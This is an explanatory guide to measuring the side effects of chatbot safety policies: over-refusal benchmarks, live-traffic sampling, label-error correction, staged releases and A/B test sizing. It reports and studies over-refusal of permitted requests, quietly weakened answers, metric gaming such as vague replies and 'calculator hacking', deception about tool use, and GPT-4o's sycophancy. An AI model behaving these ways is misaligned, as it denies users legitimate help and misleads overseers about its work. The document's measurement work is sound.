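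The company also needs a comparison. If it introduces the rule in stages, it can compare similar users under the old and new rules in the same weeks. Otherwise, it must take measurements before the launch to compare with later ones. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. It found that some protections had become worse, which testing only after the launch could not have shown.

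### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no harm"

Each limit in the last column is a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening of a measure that the company declares acceptable before the test begins. The term comes from drug trials, and the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains how to apply it. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two treatments, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

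For the carers, let *d* be the share still unsure under the new rule minus the share still unsure under the old one. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the policy passes if

upper end of the 95% interval for *d* < 3 points.

If the true worsening were exactly 3 points, the policy would have only a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

An ordinary significance test instead checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. The two tests can give opposite results, as they do here for the same observed rise from 10% to 12%.

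| Carers surveyed under each rule | 95% interval for the worsening | Statistically significant? | Within the 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.9 to 5.9 points | No | Not shown |
| 20,000 | 1.4 to 2.6 points | Yes | Yes |

With 500 carers in each group, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a rise of more than half in the number of carers left unsure. With 20,000, it would have to announce a significant worsening that it had decided in advance to tolerate. A company that treats "not significant" as a pass gives its staff a reason to run small tests. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that a smaller sample makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups any more alike.

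Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The researchers declared the treatments equally effective even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence found that 67% had based the claim on a non-significant test, and only 23% had used a suitable test with a preset limit.

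Margins can also mislead, because careless measurement makes two policies look more alike than they are, and the new one is then more likely to fall within the margin. If half of the people labelled as carers aren't carers and the rule doesn't affect them, a true worsening of 6 points among carers will look like 3.

A margin in percentage points can also be far too generous when the harm is rare. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* gives the example of a 15-point margin on a 10% risk, which would allow the risk to rise to 25%. For a harm that affects 2 users in 10,000, even a margin of 0.1 points would let it become six times as common. The table therefore has no margin for accidental overdoses. The company should acknowledge that it could never survey enough pain patients to rule out a small but serious increase.

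Finally, the company should explain why it chose a margin of 3 points and not 1 or 10. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% of them stated a margin but fewer than half justified it. Here, a 3-point margin means accepting up to 90 more unsure carers a week, and the company could ask pharmacists and carers whether the likely benefit is worth that. It should not change the margin once it has the results. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages this because researchers can hardly prove that the data didn't influence the new margin.

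### Checking a leading indicator

A leading indicator needs evidence that it tracks the outcome it stands in for. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, describes two relationships the indicator should have with that outcome. Individuals with worse scores on the indicator should tend to have worse outcomes. Across many trials, treatments that improve the indicator more should also improve the outcome more.

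Companies can check the first relationship with data from a single period, so they will be tempted to stop there. In the example, they would need to show that carers who ask again within an hour are more likely to be unsure a week later. To check the second, the company would need data from several past policy changes, and would have to show that changes that produced more repeated questions also left more carers unsure.

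The standard warning against relying on the first alone comes from heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats are associated with death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but later trials found that they increased deaths. The SPIRIT-Surrogate guidelines also cite a review of cancer trials in which only 23% of the early measures closely tracked treatments' effects on survival.

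The evidence from online products is more encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities largely agreed that an effect seen in a short experiment rarely reverses later. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that predictions made at Netflix after 14 days agreed with results after 63 days 95% of the time, although the later results would not have justified about a fifth of the launches that the early predictions supported.

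But the workshop participants also listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, and safety policies often change content quality. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, users at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Users of a chatbot that withholds useful answers might likewise send more messages per conversation for a while, and a company that measured success by message count would mistake this for an improvement.

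Participants generally agreed that an indicator works only for the kind of change a company has tested it on. An indicator that predicts the effects of notifications may fail for refusals, and few companies have run enough long experiments on safety policies to know. The company in the example should therefore describe its indicators as plausible but unproven, and follow some users for long enough to check them. It should also check the indicators separately for each group of users, because a nurse who gets no answer may ask again, while a person in crisis may leave.

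Even a good indicator can become misleading once a team tries to improve its score. If developers reward the model for reducing repeated questions, it may learn to give vague answers that sound complete, so that carers ask again less often without being better informed.

### Review dates, decisions and pauses

The company also sets the review dates in advance so that it can't keep waiting for better numbers. It might check the leading indicators after two weeks and the one-week and eight-week outcomes after ten weeks, then end the policy after six months unless someone makes a case for renewing it. Repeated reviews give a policy more chances to pass by luck, so the company should be able to use the early review to stop the policy but not to declare it safe.

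Medical protocols state who can see interim results and who makes the final decision to stop. The company should likewise name one person who can pause the rule, preferably not the person who proposed it, and a deputy for weekends. It should then write down what will trigger a pause, such as the share of carers who ask again doubling for three days in a row, or doctors judging that the rule probably contributed to a serious accidental overdose.

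A pause also has drawbacks, because the model would again give dose limits in about 800 at-risk conversations a week. The company can reduce this problem by preparing a narrower rule before launch. Users and mental health professionals told Tang and colleagues that they wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing, so the narrower rule might have the model ask who the medicine is for and give carers the limit. Some people at risk would presumably claim to be carers, and the company should record that as an expected side effect of the narrower rule.

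If the company later changes the plan, it records the date and reason and keeps the old version. Goldacre and colleagues didn't count a changed outcome as misreported if the researchers had declared the change.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs, show what outsiders lose when a company doesn't publish expected effects and limits. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these notes together with related changes to training. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm, and by 16% where the user might hurt someone else. In tests across several conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

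OpenAI did not publish the baseline rates. If "improved by 50%" means that the safe-response rate became one and a half times as high, it could have risen from 20% to 30%, which would leave the model failing in 70% of these test conversations, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave it failing in 10%. Without the baselines, readers also can't tell why self-harm cases gained more in one kind of test and less in the other. The gains are probably real, but readers can't judge whether they are large enough.

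The check for side effects is even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported "no meaningful user preference" in everyday chats but gave no sample size, margin or confidence interval. If users split evenly between replies with and without the summaries, the 95% interval for the share preferring replies with them would run from about 40% to 60% with 100 comparisons, and from 49% to 51% with 10,000. OpenAI could have described either result the same way, but the smaller test could easily have missed a clear preference for replies without the summaries. "Meaningful" may refer to a threshold that OpenAI set before the test, or to a judgment it made afterwards.

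The notes could also cause side effects. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so a few could wrongly describe a user as dangerous.

OpenAI could have made its report more informative by adding a few numbers. For example, it could have stated that it had decided beforehand that users must prefer the new replies in at least 48% of comparisons, and that they preferred them in 49.6% of about 27,000 harmless chats (interval 49.0% to 50.2%). It could also have given the same figures for harmless conversations that mention death or violence, where a mistaken note would be most likely.

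## Measuring over-refusal in tests and in live traffic

A preset limit on over-refusal is useful only if the company can measure over-refusal, and the measured rate depends heavily on the method. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused less than 2% of the harmless prompts in one public test set and nearly 29% of those in another, and neither figure measures how often it refused real users.

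### How researchers build the test sets

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts, including questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts that closely resemble the safe ones. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui and colleagues used language models to produce OR-Bench, released in 2024. It contains 80,000 prompts made by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious. The researchers also picked out a hard set of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Selecting prompts this way guarantees a high refusal rate for models like the ones used in the selection. A newer model may do well because it no longer makes the mistakes that models made in 2024, but still make others that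 the test doesn't cover.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran XSTest, the OR-Bench hard set and eight other test sets on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reply counted as a refusal only if two AI judges agreed it was. Jordan separately recorded prompts that a company's filter stopped before the model finished replying. Only Opus 5 had a substantial number of those.

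| Test set | Harmless prompts | Written refusals, range for six models | Written refusals, Opus 5 | Stopped by a filter, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject (2025) | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

The best and worst of these models differ by six prompts on XSTest, so the test can no longer rank them. It can still detect a weaker model or a clumsy instruction, as it did with the PsychoSafe prompt.

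A company also has to check whether it agrees with a test's labels. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test set whose safe prompts include a request for the chemical composition of sarin gas and a request to translate "How to make a bomb" into Spanish. Most people would probably call both harmless, but a company with a strict chemistry rule might refuse the first deliberately. A company should therefore relabel the prompts according to its own policy before it counts over-refusals.

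### Conversations, rewording and agents

XSTest and OR-Bench test models one prompt at a time. Yuan and colleagues added a test of longer conversations, with 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, such as an ethics course that discusses whether to kill one person to save five. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts in their single-prompt test. In the longer conversations, it was the best of four models but fully complied just over 60% of the time.

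Part of that drop may come from the test itself. Yuan and colleagues included the scenario only with the first prompt. For each later prompt, the model received only that prompt and up to four of its own recent answers. Many of the prompts are harmless only within their scenario, so a model that no longer had the scenario may have been right to refuse.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) found that models accepted one wording of a request and refused another with nearly the same meaning. They generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 prompts from existing test sets, which left about 10,000 prompts in all after filtering. They used an automatic similarity score to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same, so some of the rewordings may have been different requests.

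*AOR-Bench* (2026) measures over-refusal on spoken requests that only seem harmful. It reports the highest average rate, 66.2%, for Gemini 2.5. All the models refused less when they also received a written description of the background.

The widest gap between tests involves agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools instead of just replying. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of their XSTest prompts but 77.8% of harmless agent tasks. But they used only 25 XSTest prompts, and a model that refuses a tenth of such prompts would still have a 7% chance of refusing none of 25. They ran only about a dozen harmless agent tasks, three times each, and the refusal rate on a fresh batch was 42.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex refused none of the first batch. The problem is probably real for some models, but its size is very uncertain. Anthropic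 also found over-refusal in its own cybersecurity tests of coding agents, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless ones too.

### What companies report about their own models

Companies also run private tests and publish some results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic has reported very low rates of refusing harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one card, gives 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. *Section 8*, a summary of a later card, gives 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 0.71% for Opus 4.6 and 0.06% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the rate for Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model.

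These numbers should not be read as a trend, because Anthropic updates the test between cards. Refusals are also unevenly spread across topics. Opus 4.5 refused mainly prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so a chemist or a charity worker would meet far more refusals than the average suggests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that the company ran these tests without the released product's extra safeguards. Those safeguards can matter a great deal. In Jordan's results on the OR-Bench hard set, Opus 5 wrote fewer refusals than any of the other five models, which fits Anthropic's description of it, but the filter stopped nearly three times as many prompts as the model refused. Some of those blocks may have been deliberate, because Anthropic restricts certain work that could help either attackers or defenders. Still, a company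 that tests only the model can report very little over-refusal even if its users encounter a lot of it.

### Sampling real conversations

A company has to examine real conversations to learn how often it turns away users. It should sample from all of them, including those it logged as answered, because those contain the needlessly cautious answers.

A simple random sample won't contain enough of the small groups that a policy may hurt most. Suppose 95% of messages are in English, with an over-refusal rate of 0.2%, and 5% are in Swahili, with a rate of 3%. A random sample of 2,000 messages would include about 100 in Swahili and perhaps three wrong refusals among them, which could easily be bad luck. The company can instead *stratify* the sample, meaning that it draws a set number of messages from each group. With 2,000 from each language, it would find about 60 wrong refusals in Swahili. To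 get the overall rate, it weights each group by its share of traffic:

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 3% = 0.34%.

The company should also stratify by topic and kind of user. It usually doesn't know which users are nurses or security engineers, but it may know that an account belongs to a hospital or a security firm.

Reviewers then have to decide whether the policy allows the request and how much the reply helped. It is better to make the first decision before reading the reply, because seeing a refusal could lead a reviewer to think the request was suspicious.

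The scale for the second decision matters because it can group different kinds of reply together. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) follows OR-Bench in sorting replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest alternatives without answering the question, and it counts both kinds of refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from no refusal to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Its second level includes both answers that quietly omit key details and refusals that offer a useful alternative. A company monitoring side effects should separate those two, because the user knows that something is missing only when the model refuses. Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem with their category of partial refusals, which included a model saying that it didn't know Harry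 Potter's passport number.

Reviewers may not notice that an answer is weaker than it could have been unless they can compare it with another. The company can generate a second answer to the same request under the old policy, then show reviewers both without saying which is which. It should report weakened answers separately from refusals. Suppose a change cuts wrong refusals from 1.0% to 0.4% of messages but raises needlessly weakened answers from 0.5% to 1.5%. A team that counts only refusals would report a 60% drop in wrong refusals, although the share of messages with either problem has risen from 1.5% to 1.9%.

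Anthropic used real traffic to check the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1. It sampled cyber-related sessions from the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Using traffic from older models is sensible because people who keep getting blocked may stop asking, and their requests would then be missing from the newer model's logs. But because the sample was limited to purely defensive sessions, the results are weak evidence of how the filter handles ambiguous work, where mistakes are presumably more common.

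The samples also need to be large. To estimate a rate of about 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, a company needs around 19,000 labelled messages, and it needs that many from each group it wants to measure as precisely.

### Share of what?

A company can truthfully describe the same wrong refusals with very different percentages. If a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of messages, and each refusal is independent of the others, a user who sends *n* messages a week has this chance of meeting at least one:

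1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*.

If a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of benign messages, and each refusal is independent of the others, a user who sends 100 benign messages has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. For 500 messages, the chance is 92%. Wrongful refusals can therefore regularly annoy heavy users even when the rate per message looks negligible.

But wrong refusals aren't independent. Suppose every user sends 100 messages a week and all the wrong refusals fall on the 5% of users who work in security. The rate per message is still 0.5%, but the model now wrongly refuses a tenth of those users' messages. Almost all of them get a wrong refusal every week. The share of users affected is 5% instead of 39%, but the policy may have made the product useless for some of that 5%.

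Real refusals probably lie between these extremes, with considerable clustering. Jordan resubmitted the harmless prompts that each model had refused four more times and found that the models usually refused them again. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. These figures are rough, since a different rule for handling disagreements between the judges raised the range to between 22% and 35%. Under either rule, someone whose job keeps producing the same kind of question will often keep getting refused.

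Counting messages can also be misleading when people retry. A user who rewords a request and succeeds on the sixth try adds five refusals to the total, while a user who gives up after one refusal adds only one, although the second user is worse off. It therefore helps to count tasks as well, and to record whether the user eventually got an answer.

Fair descriptions of how often a model refuses can differ widely depending on the tasks tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one testing firm saw Claude Fable 5 fall back to an older model on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, while another saw it refuse nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A percentage change is also hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) a cut of about 85% in the model's biology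 blocks, but that figure means little without knowing how often the model blocked biology requests before.

For a policy change, the most useful figures are probably the share of allowed requests on the affected topics that the system refuses or gives a weakened answer to, and the share of users to whom this happens repeatedly. The rate across all messages is also worth reporting, but it would fall if users sent more unrelated requests, such as for recipes, even if the system handled the affected topics no better.

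### Correcting for labelling errors

People can't label millions of messages, so companies use software to find the refusals. The cheapest method looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Jordan found that it can overcount or undercount refusals, based on the whole collection of harmless and harmful prompts. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway, so phrase matching gave it a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the AI judges. Opus 5 tended to refuse in a conversational way, so phrase matching gave it 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore refused almost five times as often as Opus 5 according to phrase matching, but less than twice as often according to the judges.

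A classifier built to detect harmful text would miss over-refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a needless refusal is safe text, so such a classifier would correctly label it safe.

In November 2026 Khan and colleagues reported that a refusal detector and an AI judge agreed on only 52.2% of 410 replies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.22. The detector looked only at the opening of each reply and missed refusals phrased as a redirection. The 410 replies may have been harder than average, since the researchers mostly sent a reply to the judge when the detector had found no clear refusal. But agreement was even lower in their next round, at 30.6% with a kappa of 0.05, and they then had the AI judge label every reply to a harmless prompt. Their earlier figures for harmless agent tasks, including the 77.8%,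 came from the detector alone.

AI judges make mistakes, so people need to check a sample of their labels. Jordan labelled 100 replies without seeing the two judges' verdicts, and Jordan's labels matched 91% of the verdicts on which both judges agreed.

If a company knows how often its labelling software errs, it can correct the rate. The *sensitivity* is the share of true over-refusals that the software finds, and the *specificity* is the share of all other messages that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate mixes the over-refusals found with the false alarms:

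observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the software flags 2% of messages as over-refusals, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 messages, that means about 112 over-refusals. The software finds 101 of them and adds 99 false alarms, so about half of its flags are wrong, a problem similar to that of classifiers for rare harms.

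When over-refusal is rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 99.5% instead of 99%, the true rate would be 1.7%, and if it were 98%, the true rate would be zero. To estimate a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 percentage points, people would have to check about 9,500 messages that aren't over-refusals. It often takes less work to have people check everything the software reports, which removes the false alarms, and then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many over-refusals it missed.

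A policy change can also alter the software's accuracy. Suppose the true rate stays at 1.1%, but the model starts to phrase its refusals as friendly redirections and the software's sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.50. The observed rate falls from 2.0% to about 1.5%, and the team mistakes this for an improvement. A company therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity again after each policy change, separately for each language.

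### AI Watchman

Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, but they can send a model the same requests repeatedly and see whether the answers change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AI Watchman that does this. The researchers chose 421 social issues, most of them from the Pew Research Center's research topics, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. About every two weeks, the system asks each model to repeat the text of every page. It always uses the same version of each page, so Wikipedia edits can't change the results.

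In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Refusal rates varied widely by subject. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them.

AI Watchman also detected changes that no company had announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% soon afterwards. Each topic had at most ten pages, so refusals on a few pages could cause large jumps. GPT-5's rise came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

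Because a model can respond differently to the same request, Dai and colleagues sent some of the requests to GPT-4.1 100 times each. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated comparison page. The researchers concluded that abortion-related refusals had probably increased, which seems right, since a page refused 88% of the time would rarely have escaped refusal before. They could only speculate about the cause. Texas was passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but nothing in the data links the bill to the refusals.

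The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is weaker. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models would refuse a little over 1% of the time, and the apparent improvement would almost disappear. But length may not be the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs on grounds of length, yet it repeated more than 380 longer pages.

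Dai and colleagues also left out replies that changed or removed part of the text without openly refusing. They say such replies are increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5, so GPT-5's 1.2% probably understates how often it failed to do what they asked. They identified open refusals mainly by phrases from each model's first round of replies, so a model that later worded its refusals differently could seem more permissive than it is.

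Few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, so the rates are a poor guide to refusals in ordinary use. The method is good at detecting change, and a company could run a similar fixed set of requests every day alongside its samples of real traffic. It should repeat each request several times, because a single request can miss refusals. In the 100 repeats, GPT-4.1 refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman's single requests had recorded no refusal of that page.

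## Staged release and A/B tests of a safety policy

A fixed set of requests can show that a policy has changed a system's answers, but not how users react to the new ones. To find that out, a company has to apply the policy to some users and compare them with similar users who still have the old policy.

Releasing a safety policy in stages can limit the damage if the policy turns out to be bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends testing a new system offline, running it silently beside the old one, and then giving it limited control. Full release comes only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for restoring the old version. The same order suits a safety policy.

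### Running the policy silently

In *shadow mode*, a new filter checks live requests and records what it would have blocked, while the old policy still decides what users see. The company can read a sample of these records and fix obvious mistakes before they affect anyone.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent run of a checker for an AI agent. One of its rules treated repeated boilerplate as a sign that the agent had made something up. On the first live run, the rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, and it would have repeated this mistake every day. The developers fixed it the same day, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is encouraging, but if the checker ran once a day, 26 days without an alarm would still be compatible with a false alarm on one day in nine. The result also doesn't show that the checker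 catches real faults in live use.

Testing changes to the model itself takes more work, because the company has to generate answers that users will never see. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with past ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

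This method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Those tests cover only disallowed content. Predicting the rate itself was harder, and for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2.

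A company could add a grader for over-refusal, but it should check whose conversations are missing from the sample it grades. OpenAI's sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Hospitals and security firms probably use business accounts, and people with embarrassing questions may prefer temporary chats, so a similar sample could miss many of the people a new restriction affects most.

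### Releasing it to a few users

Next, the company applies the policy to perhaps 1% of users, which engineers call a *canary release*. This catches common faults. Among 1,000 users, a fault that affects one person in 100 will almost certainly appear. A fault that affects one in 2,000 has a 61% chance of affecting none of them, so a first week without faults is a reason to expand the release but provides little evidence about rare harms.

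The company also has to monitor measures unrelated to the purpose of the change, or it may miss side effects. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. The notes don't include the size of the increase.

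A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, though the change is not meant to improve it. For a filter against malware, the main measure might be the share of malicious requests that get useful help. The guardrails might be the share of legitimate security questions that the system refuses and the share of security engineers who stop using the system. Each guardrail's limit works like the non-inferiority margins in the plan.

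### Assigning users at random

A difference between the weeks before and after a launch may not be due to the new policy, because other things change too. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next, although changes to system instructions may explain some of this. An A/B test avoids this problem by running both policies in the same weeks.

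Assigning each user to the old or new policy is usually better than assigning each conversation. If the company assigns conversations, a user who is refused under the new policy can open another conversation and get the answer under the old policy. The test will then record a quick recovery that would not happen after a full launch.

The analysis also has to treat users as the unit, because messages from one person tend to be alike. If each user sends *m* messages and *r* is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, then

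equivalent number of independent messages = total messages / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If messages from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, 13,600 messages from 136 users (100 each) provide about as much information as 1,250 independent messages. A team that treats them all as independent will be far too confident in its results.

Random assignment doesn't prevent *interference*, where the policy given to one user affects what happens to another. Suppose that 100 people in each group want help with malware. All 100 succeed under the old policy, but the new policy stops 60 of its 100. If 40 of those 60 open new accounts and half of those accounts are assigned the old policy, the test will count 120 successes under the old policy and 40 under the new one. It will show a 67% reduction when the true figure is 60%.

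Interference can also hide a difference between the groups, for instance when users in both learn the same workaround from a forum. If colleagues share prompts or documents, the company can assign whole organisations instead of individuals to each group. This leaves fewer independent units, so the test needs more people.

Most users will never encounter a narrow policy, and including them in the comparison dilutes its measured effect. If a filter affects one user in 50 and drives away a tenth of those, the share of all users who leave rises by only 0.2 percentage points. The company can avoid this dilution by also running the new filter in the old-policy group, without acting on its flags. It can then compare only the users in each group who made a flagged request, measuring outcomes from each user's first such request.

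### How many users a test needs

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 1% of allowed requests, and the company wants to rule out a rise of 0.3 percentage points. It records one result per user, such as whether the system refused that user's first allowed request on the topic. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a policy that really causes a rise of 0.3 points, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that causes no rise. Statisticians call this second figure the *power*. The number of users needed in each group is

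(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.003² ≈ 13,600.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5% error rate and 80% power. The stricter 2.5% error rate used in the medicine-dose example would require about 17,300 users per group.

To detect a rise in a rare harm from 5 to 6 per 10,000 users, with a two-sided 5% error and 80% power, each group needs

(1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.0005 × 0.9995 + 0.0006 × 0.9994) / 0.0001² ≈ 863,000.

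The table shows how much the answer depends on the size of the effect.

| Aim of the test | Users per group |
|---|---|
| Rule out a 0.3-point rise in a 1% refusal rate, if the policy causes no rise | 13,600 |
| Rule out the same rise, if the policy really causes a 0.1-point rise | 32,000 |
| Detect a rise in a rare harm from 5 to 10 per 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Detect a rise in a rare harm from 5 to 6 per 10,000 | 863,000 |

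Giving the new policy to only a small share of users makes the test take longer. If 10,000 new users a week ask about the topic, an even split reaches 13,600 users per group in just under three weeks. If only 5% of them get the new policy, a test with the same statistical power takes more than 14 weeks. A company can start with a small share to catch obvious faults, then move to an even split to measure smaller ones.

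Even a huge company might struggle to find the 1.7 million relevant users needed to test for the rare harm. If the new policy did raise the rate from 5 to 6 per 10,000, about 86 extra people in the new-policy group would be harmed during the test. Investigating individual cases of severe harm as they appear therefore makes more sense than waiting for a statistically significant difference.

Adding guardrails also makes a harmless policy more likely to fail at least one. If the policy has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. The company can use fewer guardrails or raise the power of each. Raising the refusal test's power from 80% to 95% increases the number of users needed per group from 13,600 to about 23,800.

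### Checking the results early

These calculations assume that the team analyses the data once, at the end. Suppose it instead checks after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant difference. If the two policies are equally good, the chance of a false alarm is then about 14%, not 5%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. Because each check includes the data from earlier ones, the risk grows more slowly than it would if each used entirely new data.

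*Sequential methods* correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under Pocock's rule, a team that plans five looks stops only if the p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, is below about 0.016 instead of 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts extremely low and rises to about 0.001 at the second look and 0.041 at the last. Both rules keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

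Keeping 80% power in the rare-harm test requires raising the maximum size of each group from 863,000 to about 1.06 million under Pocock's rule, or to about 887,000 under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. Pocock's rule is more likely to stop a bad policy early, which may justify the larger test when the harm is serious. A team with a dashboard that updates all day can instead use an *always-valid* confidence interval, which lets the team check the results any number of times. This interval is wider than an ordinary one, so the team needs more data to reach the same conclusion.

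### Keeping a comparison group

If the results are good, the company can expand the policy to everyone except a small *holdback group*, perhaps 1% of users, who keep the old version for a few months. This helps detect slow effects, such as nurses gradually giving up on a tool.

A holdback group is easy to defend when the policy only changes how refusals are worded, but much harder when it means withholding a safeguard from people at risk. In the second case, the company can roll out the policy to everyone within a few weeks, in random order. Users who are still waiting serve as the comparison group, but only until they receive the policy.

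### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though not a safety policy, shows how a change in behaviour can pass every test when none of them measures the side effect.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers created many versions and narrowed them down to the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

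Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a slightly different account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Either way, people who knew the model well had doubts, and OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test liked it.

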